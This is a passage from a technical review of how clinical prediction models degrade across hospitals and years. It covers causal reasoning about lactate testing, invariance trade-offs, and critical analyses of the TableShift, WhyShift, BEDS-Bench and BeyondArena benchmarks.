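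Finally, the definition of the outcome can change. In 2016, an international group redefined sepsis by organ dysfunction instead of signs of inflammation, which changed who counts as a case. Rhee and colleagues avoided diagnosis codes because clinicians differ in when they diagnose sepsis and US hospitals moved to a new edition of the codes just as the reporting rule began. Death is a more stable outcome than sepsis or length of stay. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* (2026) defines a long stay as more than four days, and notes that discharge criteria, social support and bed management can change what that threshold means.

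### What tables lack

The augmentations used on images have no generic counterpart for a row of clinical data. Adding a little noise makes sense for a heart rate but not for sex or a diagnosis code. Columns also constrain one another, so changing one alone can produce an impossible record, such as ventilator settings for a patient who is not on a ventilator. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, add that many structures that make learning effective on images, such as edge-detecting filters, have no clinical equivalent.

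Units are a simpler difference. A lactate of 2.0 millimoles per litre equals 18 milligrams per decilitre, but a model trained on the first unit would treat 18 as extreme, far above the 4.0 at which the US sepsis rule calls for large amounts of fluid. Lasko and colleagues point out that units can vary, and be mislabelled, even within one data set.

Columns can also vanish. An example adapted from Zhou and colleagues shows that this can do more damage than merely removing information. Let X₁, ε and δ be independent standard normal variables, and let

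X₂ = −3X₁ + ε and Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + δ

At the first hospital both columns are available, and the best model predicts 3X₁ + X₂, with a mean squared error of 1. The second hospital never measures X₁, and the software fills in zero, so the model's prediction is just X₂. The effects of X₁ cancel in the outcome, since Y = ε + δ, so the prediction error is Y − X₂ = 3X₁ + δ and the mean squared error is 10. Predicting the average outcome for every patient would give a mean squared error of 2. The model's error is five times larger because its weight on X₂ was suitable only when X₁ was also available.

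The same measurement may be recorded under a different label after a hospital changes its software. When the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III data replaced its bedside system in 2008, the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Nestor and colleagues had experts merge such items, as well as three separate glucose measurements, which reduced 181 raw measurements to 68 clinical concepts.

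Harmonization of this kind usually keeps only what the systems have in common. Avati and colleagues combined MIMIC-III with a children's intensive care database from Zhejiang in China. MIMIC-III has 6,646 types of charted events and the Chinese database has 19. MIMIC-III records which fluids a patient received, but the Chinese database has only their volumes, so the researchers discarded the fluid types. A harmonized comparison therefore tests a model on fewer inputs than either hospital could supply, and the performance gap may be smaller or larger than it would be for a model that uses all the available data.

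### What sequences add

In a sequence, the timing of measurements becomes part of the data. Nestor and colleagues sorted 181 variables into hourly slots, and more than 90% of the values were still missing. For each variable and hour, they record the last known value, a mask showing whether the variable was measured in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. Two of these three numbers therefore describe when staff took measurements.

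Rules about when to test can tie the testing schedule to the patient's state. The US sepsis rule requires a second lactate test if the first result exceeds 2.0 mmol/L. The number of lactate tests therefore partly reflects the first result at a hospital that follows the rule, but mostly reflects length of stay at a hospital that repeats every test each morning.

Developers also have to choose when the model makes its prediction, and a poor choice can reveal the outcome to the model. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design in which sequences run from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, but cover the entire stay for those who don't. The model can then identify patients without sepsis by their longer stays or by events that usually come shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator. It scores well in testing, but during a real stay nobody knows yet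 when the sequence will end.

Patients also contribute unequal amounts of data. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) notes that doctors test severely ill patients more often, and that patients who live longer contribute more sequences. Capping the number of sequences per patient only partly reduced the bias toward longer-lived patients.

Treatment adds another difficulty because a clinical sequence records both the patient's state and clinicians' response to it. A normal blood pressure may belong to a healthy patient or to a very sick one on a drug that raises it. A deployed model can also affect these records when its alerts change what doctors do.

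### A causal graph with the hospital in it

Causal graphs help to work out which relations will survive a change of hospital. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Butler and colleagues add a variable for the environment, whose arrows mark the parts of the process that differ between hospitals. The lactate example looks like this:

**hospital → test ordered ← illness → lactate level**

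In the causal graph, an arrow leads from the hospital to the test order, but none leads from the hospital to illness or the lactate level. The share of sick patients, p(illness), and p(lactate level | illness) are therefore the same at every hospital. But p(test ordered | illness) differs between hospitals, which also changes p(illness | test ordered), the share of tested patients who are sick.

The test order is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables, in this case the hospital and the patient's illness. The illness is equally common among all patients at the two hospitals, but among tested patients, 47% are ill at one hospital and 10% at the other. Hospital and illness become associated because looking only at tested patients conditions on the collider, which links its causes. Conditioning on a collider also produced the false relation between asthma and heart failure among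 admitted patients.

The effect of a shift also depends on whether a model predicts from causes or from effects. Butler and colleagues use a graph in which smoking causes lung cancer and lung cancer causes weight loss. If a hospital merely has more smokers, p(cancer | smoking) stays the same and a model based on smoking remains valid. If broader screening finds cancers earlier, patients have lost less weight at diagnosis, and a model that infers cancer from weight loss fails. Only diagnosis involves inferring causes from effects, because a future death can't cause today's laboratory results, though an underlying illness can cause both.

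Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a conditional distribution p(y|z), where z is some set of inputs, stays stable across environments under two conditions. The process that generates the outcome y must not change, and no open path between the inputs and the outcome in the causal graph may include an arrow that varies across environments. A path is open if it carries a statistical association once z is known. These conditions are general and exact, but applying them requires knowing the graph.

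Sometimes no useful set of inputs meets the condition. In the lactate example, a patient's result also reveals that someone ordered the test, which opens the path to the hospital. With ordinary conditioning, the only stable prediction is the base rate of 10% for everyone.

A model can still do better by using what the result would mean if doctors tested everybody. A high lactate is three times as common in sick patients as in well ones, so it triples the prior odds of 1 to 9, giving a risk of 25%. A normal result gives 5%, and an untested patient keeps the base rate of 10%. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that such interventional distributions can be stable when no ordinary conditional distribution is, but these distributions can't always be estimated from the training data. Estimation works here only because testing depends on illness alone. If doctors also reacted to some other sign of high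 lactate, the tested patients would no longer represent the rest.

### The price of invariance

An invariant predictor is one whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. The rule just described is invariant across the two hospitals, and the example shows its price:

| | AUROC, selective hospital | AUROC, routine hospital | Mean predicted risk, routine hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
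| Model trained at the selective hospital | 0.87 | 0.66 | 37% |
| Rule that ignores the decision to test | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10% |

The invariant rule ranks patients somewhat better at the routine hospital and is far better calibrated there, since 10% of the patients are in fact sick, but at the selective hospital it discards most of the available information.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on the size of the shift. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with a simple equation:

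y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

Here x is a causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is the strength of r's relation to the outcome. The value of s is 1 in training and may differ in use. Suppose the features are independent, the noise has variance 1, and r contributes variance B when s = 1. A model that keeps r has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²B, and a model that drops r has an error of 1 + s²B. If the relation reverses (s = −1), dropping r is better, with an error of 1 + B instead of 1 + 4B. The two models have equal error at s = ½, so dropping r reduces error only if the relation loses more than half its strength.

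Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in bicycle rental data, training on each season in turn and testing on the others. A model with all the weather variables had an average error of 51, compared with 58 for a model with only the stable ones. But the first model's errors varied over a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model. A hospital that cares most about the worst case might prefer the stable model, even though it is less accurate on average.

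There is little evidence so far from clinical tables that causal features generalize better. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared feature sets on 16 tabular tasks, including hospital mortality, readmission and sepsis. In every task, models using all features were more accurate than models using only causal ones, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. The all-feature models also had no larger a drop in accuracy between the two.

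Machlanski and colleagues object that the experiment did not meet the conditions of the theory, which guarantees stability only if the inputs include all the causes of the outcome. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as age in a task on public health insurance, had some of the largest shifts in their relation to the outcome, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, but they argue that its assumptions are unrealistic for tables of this kind, and the objection largely supports this argument. On the mortality task, Nastl and Hardt could confidently class only five of 7,491 columns as causes, and the true causes of a death are mostly processes in the body that no column records.

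Lasko and colleagues conclude, more radically, that if local practice makes nearly every recorded variable unstable, removing the unstable ones could be disastrous. They propose dividing the model in two. A process model, fitted separately at each hospital, would estimate the patient's actual condition from the local record, and a shared disease model would predict the outcome from that condition.

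Lasko and colleagues' best example comes from eye scans. A system's error rate in deciding which patients to refer rose from 5.5% to 46% on a different type of scanner. The system had two stages, the first of which mapped the layers of tissue, and retraining only that stage reduced the error rate to 3%. This worked because experts could see the tissue layers and label them. A patient's true state is harder to label from a row of laboratory values, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of this approach for health records.

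### What unlabelled records cannot reveal

A hospital considering a model usually has plenty of its own records but not yet the relevant outcomes. It can use these records to detect a change in p(x), but not to determine whether p(y|x) has changed.

At two hospitals, 30% of patients have low blood pressure when the model makes its prediction. At the first, 24% of these patients die, and 4% of the others die. The second hospital treats low blood pressure faster after the prediction time, and 10% of each group die. The inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, and overall mortality is 10% at both.

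Any algorithm trained on data from elsewhere and given unlabelled records from one of these hospitals must make the same predictions on average for both, because their records follow the same distribution. If it gives patients with low blood pressure a risk of q, its errors at the two hospitals are |q − 0.24| and |q − 0.10|. These add up to at least 0.14, so the prediction is wrong by at least 7 percentage points at one of the hospitals. More unlabelled records don't help, and neither does knowing the overall death rate, but outcomes do. Among 100 patients with low blood pressure, about 24 would die at one hospital and 10 at the other, so the number of deaths would usually show which hospital the records came from.

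Unlabelled data can be enough with an additional assumption. Under label shift, p(x|y) is fixed, so we can sometimes infer the new frequency of the outcome from a change in the inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for missing entries that are not marked as missing, as with the vaccinations. If entries go missing purely at random, comparing how often each column is filled in at the two hospitals is enough to find the best predictor for the new hospital, even though the true rates of missing data remain unknown. But if sicker patients have more complete records, as Rusanov and colleagues found for laboratory results, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

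### Which assumption holds

Theory can derive what follows from an assumption about a shift, but it can't say which assumption is true at a given hospital. Some assumptions are doubtful from the start. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, model a record x as the product of the patient's physiological state z and the local practice c, and the outcome y as a product of z alone:

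x ~ p(x | z, c) and y ~ p(y | z)

This assumption is the basis for training a model to ignore the hospital. It fits differences in documentation well, but it also implies that a hospital's treatment has no direct effect on survival. Even if the assumption holds, p(y|x) can change, as in the lactate example, because the model receives x and not z.

A failed correction is also hard to interpret. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (2025) found that models generally did worse at other sites, where the inputs had different distributions, and that importance weighting barely helped. This suggests that covariate shift was not the main cause of the drop in performance, but doesn't prove it, because a flexible model might gain nothing from weighting even under pure covariate shift. Zhou and colleagues note that when the two populations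 overlap, weighting is needed under covariate shift only if the model is too simple to fit the true relation.

In the lung surgery study, the mix of procedures, the surgical approach and the processing of blood pressure data all differed between hospitals, and the investigators could not determine how much of the lost accuracy each shift explained. Lasko and colleagues knew of no experiment that measures how much such differences in care contribute to failures in general, compared with avoidable errors by developers.

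Labelled data from several hospitals can refute the assumption that a relation is invariant, for example by showing that the relation between a test order and death differs among them. But even if that relation is the same at ten hospitals, an eleventh may have a different rule for ordering the test. Butler and colleagues therefore want clinicians and others with local knowledge to help draw the graph before anyone chooses a method. A doctor at the new hospital may already know that everyone there gets a lactate test on arrival.

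## Benchmarks built from tabular data and health records

A benchmark fixes the data, the split between training and test cases, and the measure of success, so that researchers can compare methods from different teams. Benchmarks for distribution shifts in tabular data are newer than those for images, and few consist only of health records. Most mix hospital data with surveys, school records or traffic data, or contain no medical data.

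Two tabular benchmarks from 2023, TableShift and WhyShift, seem to contradict each other. In-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy well on TableShift but often poorly on WhyShift. Much of the difference comes from how each benchmark selects its data and measures performance.

### TableShift

Gardner and colleagues built TableShift from 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. Four use hospital records, three use national health surveys, and the rest cover subjects such as income, voting and school exercises. For each task, they held out one group of people, such as patients with public insurance, and trained up to 19 methods on the others, with 100 tuning trials per method.

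The gaps below are in percentage points and are for XGBoost or LightGBM. Both programs train gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The last column gives the change in accuracy for a rule that predicts "no" for everybody, which depends only on the outcome rates.

| Health task | Training group → test group | Shift gap | Outcome rate, ID → OOD | Change for the "no" rule |
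|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after an ICU stay | Other insurance → Medicare or Medicaid | −6.30 | 8.5% → 12.4% | −3.9 |
| Sepsis within 6 hours | Up to 47 hours in the ICU → longer | −6.05 | 1.2% → 7.5% | −6.3 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Other admission sources → emergency room | −5.94 | 41.6% → 49.4% | −7.8 |
| High blood lead in children | Higher income → near or below the poverty line | −5.12 | 2.9% → 8.0% | −5.1 |
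| Diabetes | White → other racial and ethnic groups | −4.48 | 12.7% → 17.4% | −4.7 |
| Hypertension | Normal weight or less → overweight or obese | −4.36 | 40.2% → 58.4% | −18.2 |
| ICU stay of more than 3 days | Other insurance → Medicare | −3.39 | 39.8% → 45.6% | −5.8 |

(Medicare is US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid is for people with low incomes. Gardner and colleagues define readmission as a return within 30 days, but rates of 42% to 49% suggest that the label also includes later returns.)

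The "no" rule uses no patient information, yet on every task except ICU mortality it loses about as much accuracy as the trained model, or more. Most of these gaps are therefore no larger than the change in the outcome rate alone could produce.

Many of the trained models were no more accurate than this rule. On the sepsis task, all 12 methods had an ID accuracy of 98.8%, the same as the rule, and 11 of them matched its OOD accuracy of 92.5%. On ICU mortality, 11 of 17 methods matched the rule to three digits on both test sets. These accuracies are almost no help in judging whether a model can recognize patients at risk, which would require the AUROC or another measure of ranking.

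The ICU mortality gap also depends on the choice of model. LightGBM fell from 94.6% to 88.3% accuracy, while CatBoost, a third program for gradient-boosted trees, fell only from 93.4% to 89.2%. The ID test set has just 890 stays, so the 95% confidence interval for LightGBM's ID accuracy runs from 92.8% to 95.9%.

### What explains 99% of OOD accuracy

Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. When Gardner and colleagues add the change in the outcome rate as a second predictor, the two together explain 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. This sounds like a law of tabular shift, but much of it is arithmetic. Let p and q be the outcome rates in the ID and OOD data. For the rule that predicts "no" for everybody,

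OOD accuracy = (1 − q) = ID accuracy − (q − p)

For a model that has learned nothing, ID accuracy and the change in the outcome rate therefore fully determine OOD accuracy. Gardner and colleagues use the squared difference between p and q, so their fit is not exactly this identity, but models that behave like the rule still push the fit towards a high value.

Pooling the tasks also contributes to the correlation. Sepsis models are about 99% accurate on ID data and readmission models about 65%, because the outcomes differ in frequency and difficulty. A correlation across such different tasks doesn't show that the better of two models for the same task will stay better after a shift. For predicting who has public health insurance, ten methods had ID accuracies between 80.3% and 81.4% but OOD accuracies between 58.8% and 69.0%.

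TableShift includes only data sets on which tuned tree models had a statistically significant gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Where several splits seemed plausible, Gardner and colleagues held out each group in turn and kept the split with the largest gap. The benchmark's average gap is therefore not a valid estimate of how much accuracy models lose under a typical shift.

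The records in the sepsis task come from two hospitals. Gardner and colleagues first trained on one hospital and tested on the other, but they found no gap in accuracy, so they split the data by time in the ICU instead. The discarded result is arguably more relevant to a hospital than the one in the benchmark, but it isn't good evidence of successful transfer, because accuracy on an outcome as rare as sepsis hardly changes unless the outcome rate does.

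None of the 15 tasks splits the data by calendar year, and none of the health tasks holds out a hospital for testing, although the readmission data cover ten years and 130 US facilities.

### Trees against robust methods

No method consistently beat tuned tree models. On average, CatBoost reached 99.4% of the best OOD accuracy that any method achieved on each task, and XGBoost and LightGBM each reached 96.4%.

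Gardner and colleagues also report that methods designed for robustness had smaller shift gaps than ordinary models but lower ID accuracy. However, the averages cover different tasks. Those for the ordinary models include a task on school exercises, in which accuracy fell by about 35 points, and the methods that use information about environments did not run on that task. On the nine tasks that both kinds completed, CatBoost, the best ordinary model, was more accurate than all seven methods that use environments, and its accuracy fell less under shift. CatBoost's average accuracy fell by 3.5 points, from 85.3% to 81.8%, while that of invariant risk minimization, for example, fell from 80.0% to 74.9%.

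### How WhyShift separates two kinds of shift

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes WhyShift, a benchmark designed to identify which part of the distribution changed. It uses five data sets on income, public insurance, changes of address, taxi trips and road accidents. Liu and colleagues trained more than 86,000 configurations of 22 methods, mostly on one US state or city, and tested them on another.

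To divide a loss of accuracy between p(x) and p(y|x), they compare the two populations on the kinds of cases that both contain. Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs at the source and q(x) the distribution at the target. The shared distribution is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is small wherever either population has few cases. In practice, Liu and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that a row comes from the target. They use this probability to reweight both samples, so that each has the shared mix of inputs. Any difference in error that remains must come from p(y|x).

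Suppose that 80% of the patients at one hospital are young and 20% are old, and that a second hospital has the reverse mix. A model from the first hospital makes wrong predictions for 5% of young patients at both hospitals. For old patients, it makes wrong predictions for 15% at the first hospital and 25% at the second. The shared distribution is half young and half old.

| Hospital and patient mix | Error rate | Increase | Attributed to |
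|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, its own mix | 7% | | |
| First hospital, shared mix | 10% | 3 points | Covariate shift |
| Second hospital, shared mix | 15% | 5 points | Concept shift |
| Second hospital, its own mix | 21% | 6 points | Covariate shift |

Of the 14 points lost, 9 are due to covariate shift and 5 to concept shift. The calculation needs outcomes from the second hospital, and it is reliable only if the two populations overlap.

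Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs (80% elsewhere in the paper). As in TableShift, these pairs all had large losses, so the figure doesn't describe shifts in general. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised in 2025), a version of the same paper, extended the study to eight data sets and 45 methods. Concept shift remained the most common kind of shift, and robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones.

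WhyShift's division has no separate category for label shift, which changes both p(x) and p(y|x), so the method splits the effect of label shift between the two. A change in the outcome rate, the factor most closely associated with the gaps in TableShift, could therefore appear partly as concept shift in WhyShift, which makes the two benchmarks easier to reconcile.

### A missing column can look like concept shift

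One case in WhyShift shows how concept shift may arise from a missing variable. A model that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and concept shift accounted for 89% of the loss. To find where the relation between the features and income differed, Liu and colleagues trained one model in each place and used a small decision tree to describe the people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college-educated people in business, legal and educational jobs. Because Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, they suspected that the missing variable was English proficiency. Adding it from the original census data reduced the loss to 2.1 points.

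The relation between the recorded columns and income thus changed a lot, even though the relation between a person's full circumstances and income may have changed little. Concept shift therefore depends partly on which columns are recorded. The English proficiency column made no significant difference when Liu and colleagues tested the Californian model in South Dakota. In hospital data, the counterpart of English proficiency might be frailty or the reason for a lactate test.

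### When better ID accuracy stops helping

Liu and colleagues plotted ID against OOD accuracy separately for each shift. In the table, R² is the share of variance in OOD accuracy that a straight line explains.

| Task and shift | Points lost | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| High income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
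| Recent move, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| High income, younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits best in the last two cases, where covariate shift dominates. Liu and colleagues constructed the last case by changing the mix of ages, because they found few natural examples. The relation between the type of shift and the fit is far from exact, since the taxi data have the most concept shift but a middling fit, and seven selected cases can't establish a rule. But they do limit TableShift's advice that improving ID accuracy will probably improve OOD accuracy, because where concept shift is strong, the best model on ID data may be a poor choice for the new place.

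Tree models had competitive accuracy on the target data in six of the seven cases, but their accuracy dropped as much from source to target as that of other methods. Their advantage seems to come from fitting the source data better. The ranking of methods also changed from one shift to another, so a method's average rank in a benchmark is a weak predictor of its rank at a particular hospital.

Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggested that covariate shift, not concept shift, drives the gaps that ID accuracy and label shift don't explain. Their measure of concept shift can't support this, because it never uses outcomes from the target and so can't detect a change in p(y|x). It passes inputs from both populations through a neural network trained on the source and compares the network's internal features. Their measures of covariate and concept shift have a correlation of 0.99, mainly because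 of two tasks, ICU length of stay and ICU mortality, for which both measures are in the tens of billions. No other task exceeds 14 million on either measure.

WhyShift contains no medical data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute concept shift in tabular data to missing variables. Health records lack many important variables, so one would expect concept shift to be common in them too, but this inference from other fields still has to be confirmed on clinical data.

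### BEDS-Bench

BEDS-Bench uses only health records, which come from MIMIC-III in Boston and the children's database in Zhejiang. Avati and colleagues defined three prediction tasks: death in hospital, a remaining stay of more than three days, and a remaining stay of more than seven days.

Merging the two databases required a different method for almost every table. The hospitals used different editions of the international diagnosis codes, and one Chinese code could correspond to several American ones. The Chinese database named drugs in free text, so software had to extract standard codes from it. Avati and colleagues kept only the laboratory tests that had a code in LOINC, a standard vocabulary. These were 137 of 727 tests in Boston and 118 of 822 in Zhejiang.

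They then divided the patients by age group and database, by sex and by age among adults. Within each division, they trained seven kinds of model on one group and tested them on all the groups. To make the comparisons fair, they cut every training set to the size of the smallest. This left only about 6,100 patients for the model of Boston adults, although nearly five times as many were available. The smaller training sets may be one reason the models were mediocre even on ID data.

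The input format is a more serious weakness. Six of the seven models received only the patient's age, total fluid volumes, and a yes or no for whether each code appeared in the first 24 hours. These inputs showed that lactate had been measured but not whether the result was high. BEDS-Bench therefore tests mostly whether patterns of care carry over from one group to another. These patterns depend on local habits, so models that also use the measured values might transfer better.

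### From younger to older adults

The results by age are the easiest to interpret, because all the patients come from one hospital. The models learned from patients aged 15 to 50 and predicted in-hospital death. The seventh model, a recurrent network, receives the codes in time order.

| Age of test patients | Share who died | AUROC, random forest | AUROC, recurrent network | ECE, random forest |
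|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–50 (ID) | 7.2% | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.119 |
| 50–60 | 9.7% | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.185 |
| 60–70 | 11.9% | 0.712 | 0.744 | 0.201 |
| 70–80 | 14.6% | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.220 |
| Over 80 | 19.9% | 0.623 | 0.667 | 0.264 |

Ranking performance stays steady for patients in their fifties and then declines at older ages. One plausible reason is that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, can't extrapolate. Its trees have no branches for ages above 50, so it treats an 85-year-old like a 50-year-old with the same codes. But death may also be harder to predict in very old patients. Telling these explanations apart would require a model trained on patients over 80, but Avati and colleagues give results only for models trained on the youngest group.

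The calibration errors need even more caution. A model that predicted zero risk for every patient would have an ECE equal to the death rate, which is 0.072 in the youngest group. The random forest's ECE in that group is 0.119, so it was worse calibrated than the zero-risk model even before any shift. From the youngest group to the oldest, the random forest's ECE rose by 0.145, while the zero-risk model's would rise by 0.127. The higher death rate alone would therefore produce most of the same apparent loss of calibration in a model that ignored all patient data.

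A model does not always perform worse on a different group of patients. A random forest trained on men had an AUROC of 0.814 on men and 0.823 on women, with almost identical calibration errors.

### Is it fair to test an adult model on children?

The most dramatic results in BEDS-Bench come from seven models trained on adults in Boston and tested on children in Zhejiang. Their AUROC for predicting mortality ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. Three scored below 0.5, which means they tended to assign higher risk to children who survived than to children who died. Models trained on the Zhejiang children scored between 0.75 and 0.83, so the same inputs could be used to predict mortality in this group.

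The test is hard to defend as a measure of generalization. Age, country, hospital, record system, treatment and years all change at once, so a failure can't be traced to any one of them. The test also has little bearing on practice, because few hospitals would knowingly use a model for adults in a children's ICU. Avati and colleagues accept that such generalization may be unreasonable to expect and clinically irrelevant, but they argue that a safe model should still be somewhat robust in obviously unfamiliar conditions, for example by not ranking patients worse than chance.

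The argument is stronger for confidence than for ranking. A model cannot learn from its training data how a four-year-old's codes relate to death, so an AUROC near 0.5 is understandable. A confident wrong prediction is more dangerous, because a clinician may act on it. A benchmark of extreme shifts is therefore best suited to testing whether a model can detect when it should not be used.

Calibration error can improve even when a model fails on a new population, so it isn't enough on its own. Logistic regression's AUROC was 0.706 on Boston adults and only 0.459 on the Chinese children, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.201 to 0.114. The children's lower death rate probably explains part of that improvement.

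Avati and colleagues also tested the adult models on newborns from the same hospital in Boston. The AUROC ranged from 0.122 to 0.946. Only 0.5% of the newborns died, so the test set of about 1,530 contains roughly eight deaths. Ranking a few patients differently could change these values considerably, so we can't tell from them which models generalize to newborns.

### Missing columns and later years

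A benchmark can also isolate a single kind of change. One design deletes columns from the test data one at a time, in order of importance to the prediction, or at random. Because the remaining values and outcomes stay the same, any drop in performance must come from the missing columns and how the model handles them.

Some eICU hospitals have no infusion data at all, so dozens of related columns are missing together, while others may record the same drug in another table. Deleting columns at random does not reproduce this pattern, because it spreads the missing columns over unrelated variables and often leaves a close substitute in place. A test meant to resemble a new hospital would have to remove whole groups of columns that depend on the same device or software.

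The Wild-Time benchmark (2022) includes mortality and readmission tasks from MIMIC-IV, which test models on patients from later periods than those in the training data. MIMIC-IV dates patients only to three-year periods, so investigators cannot date a drop in performance precisely enough to match it to a sudden change such as the 2015 sepsis reporting rule, which falls in the middle of a period.

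### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many tables and then makes predictions for a new table without further training. It receives the new table's labelled rows together with the row to be predicted and infers the outcome from them, which is called in-context learning. This is attractive for hospitals with few patients because they do not have to tune a model.

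*Beyond IID* (2026) tests such models on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets selected by hand from 1,128 candidates. In some data sets, a random split matches the intended use. In others, the test rows come after the training rows in time. In the rest, whole groups, such as customers, countries or hospitals, are absent from the training data. The benchmark compares three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight conventional ones, including tuned tree models and neural networks. It uses AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes, which avoids TableShift's main difficulty with rare events.

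The foundation models were significantly better than all the other models on 50% of the data sets, and at least one of them tied with the best conventional model on another 20%. They did worse on the temporal and grouped data sets, but the temporal result is due to size. Of the temporal data sets, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and current foundation models perform poorly on tables that large. When all the properties were analyzed together, only two significantly worsened the best foundation model's rank: more than 100,000 rows, and a split that tests on unseen groups.

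A hospital's data can fall on either side of this limit, depending on what each row represents. MIMIC-IV has fewer than 100,000 rows if each row is an ICU stay, but a single hospital has millions if each row is an hour, as for a continuous warning system.

The weakness on unseen groups is more worrying for clinical use, because a new hospital is such a group. But a group can also be a single customer or patient with many rows, and the overall result doesn't separate these cases. Part of the deficit may come from the test procedure. BeyondArena removes or replaces the column that identifies the group, which helps most models, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without this step. BeyondArena also tuned and ensembled the conventional models but ran the foundation models with their default settings. However, several of BeyondArena's developers work on TabPFN-2.6 or TabICLv2, so a bias in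 the benchmark would more plausibly have favoured the foundation models.

BeyondArena ranks models but doesn't report how much each model's performance drops from ID to OOD data. A foundation model could rank first on patients from a later year and still be much less accurate on them than on earlier patients. Developers have also begun to build models, such as *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), specifically to handle change over time.

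When the developers replaced the grouped split with a random one on two data sets, the models' ranking agreed only moderately with the original (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.49 and 0.60). In any study of several hospitals, a random split puts patients from every hospital into both training and test data, so it can lead model developers to choose the wrong model as well as overestimate its performance.

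### What a clinical benchmark still needs

Hospitals most need to know how well a model will perform on next year's patients and on patients at another hospital. The public databases make it hard to test both at once, because eICU covers many hospitals but only two years, while MIMIC-IV covers many years at only one hospital. A better benchmark would include several years of data from each of many hospitals, with true dates given at least to the month. Researchers could then train on earlier data from some hospitals, test on later data from others, and see whether a change in time or a change of hospital reduces performance more.

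A better benchmark would keep the raw sequences of measurements, with their original codes and units, because tables of summary statistics fix in advance which gaps, delays and code changes a model is tested on. The choice of splits should not depend on their results. If the benchmark kept hospitals where the shift did no harm, it could show how often shifts are harmful, which neither TableShift nor WhyShift can do.

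Labels for the causes of shifts would be the most valuable addition and the most laborious, because someone at each hospital would have to record when it changed its software, introduced a new laboratory test or revised its admission rules. The method behind WhyShift can attribute a drop in performance to a change in p(y|x), but only such a record could link the drop to a new treatment protocol. The labels would also allow researchers to test remedies fairly, on the shifts they are meant to correct. For example, a correction for covariate shift would not be judged on data where the units had changed.

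For each hospital, the results should include a comparison model trained on local data. Liu and colleagues compare the two models with a ratio called relative regret:

relative regret = (error of the imported model / error of the best local model) − 1

If an imported model misclassifies 12% of patients at a new hospital and the best local model misclassifies 10%, the regret is 20%. If the local model also misclassifies 12%, the regret is zero, and any shift gap, however large, arises because the new patients are harder to predict.

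A clinical benchmark should measure more than error rates, and could follow Van Calster and colleagues' recommendations on ranking, calibration and clinical utility. It should also state the number of deaths or sepsis cases in every test set, so that readers can discount results based on as few as eight events.

Several of these requirements conflict with patient privacy. Exact dates, which MIMIC conceals, help to identify patients. Small groups pose a privacy risk as well as a statistical problem. Avati and colleagues left out a comparison by race because some groups had too few patients. Hospitals could get around these restrictions by keeping their records, running the models on their own computers and publishing only the scores. But outsiders could not then inspect the data for errors, and every hospital would need staff to prepare the records in the same way.

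Harmonizing records from different hospitals into a common set of columns hides some of the differences that make models fail. But if a benchmark keeps each hospital's original codes, many models will not run at a second hospital. A benchmark could offer both versions of the same patients' data, and the difference in a model's scores would show how much of its robustness is due to the harmonization.

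## Studies of models across years and hospitals

Some researchers study shifts that occurred in practice by training models on records from one period or place and testing them on records from another. Benchmark results don't show how quickly a model's performance declines in ordinary use or how much it typically drops at another hospital, because the benchmark's designers choose the splits. Studies of naturally occurring shifts can measure how large a drop is and when it begins, but they seldom identify its cause, because patients, treatment and record-keeping tend to change together.

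### The 2008 change of record system

Nestor and colleagues signed a data agreement that gave them the true year of every stay in MIMIC-III. They selected 21,877 first ICU stays of at least 36 hours and used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the ICU. For each test year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years, as a hospital that retrains annually would.

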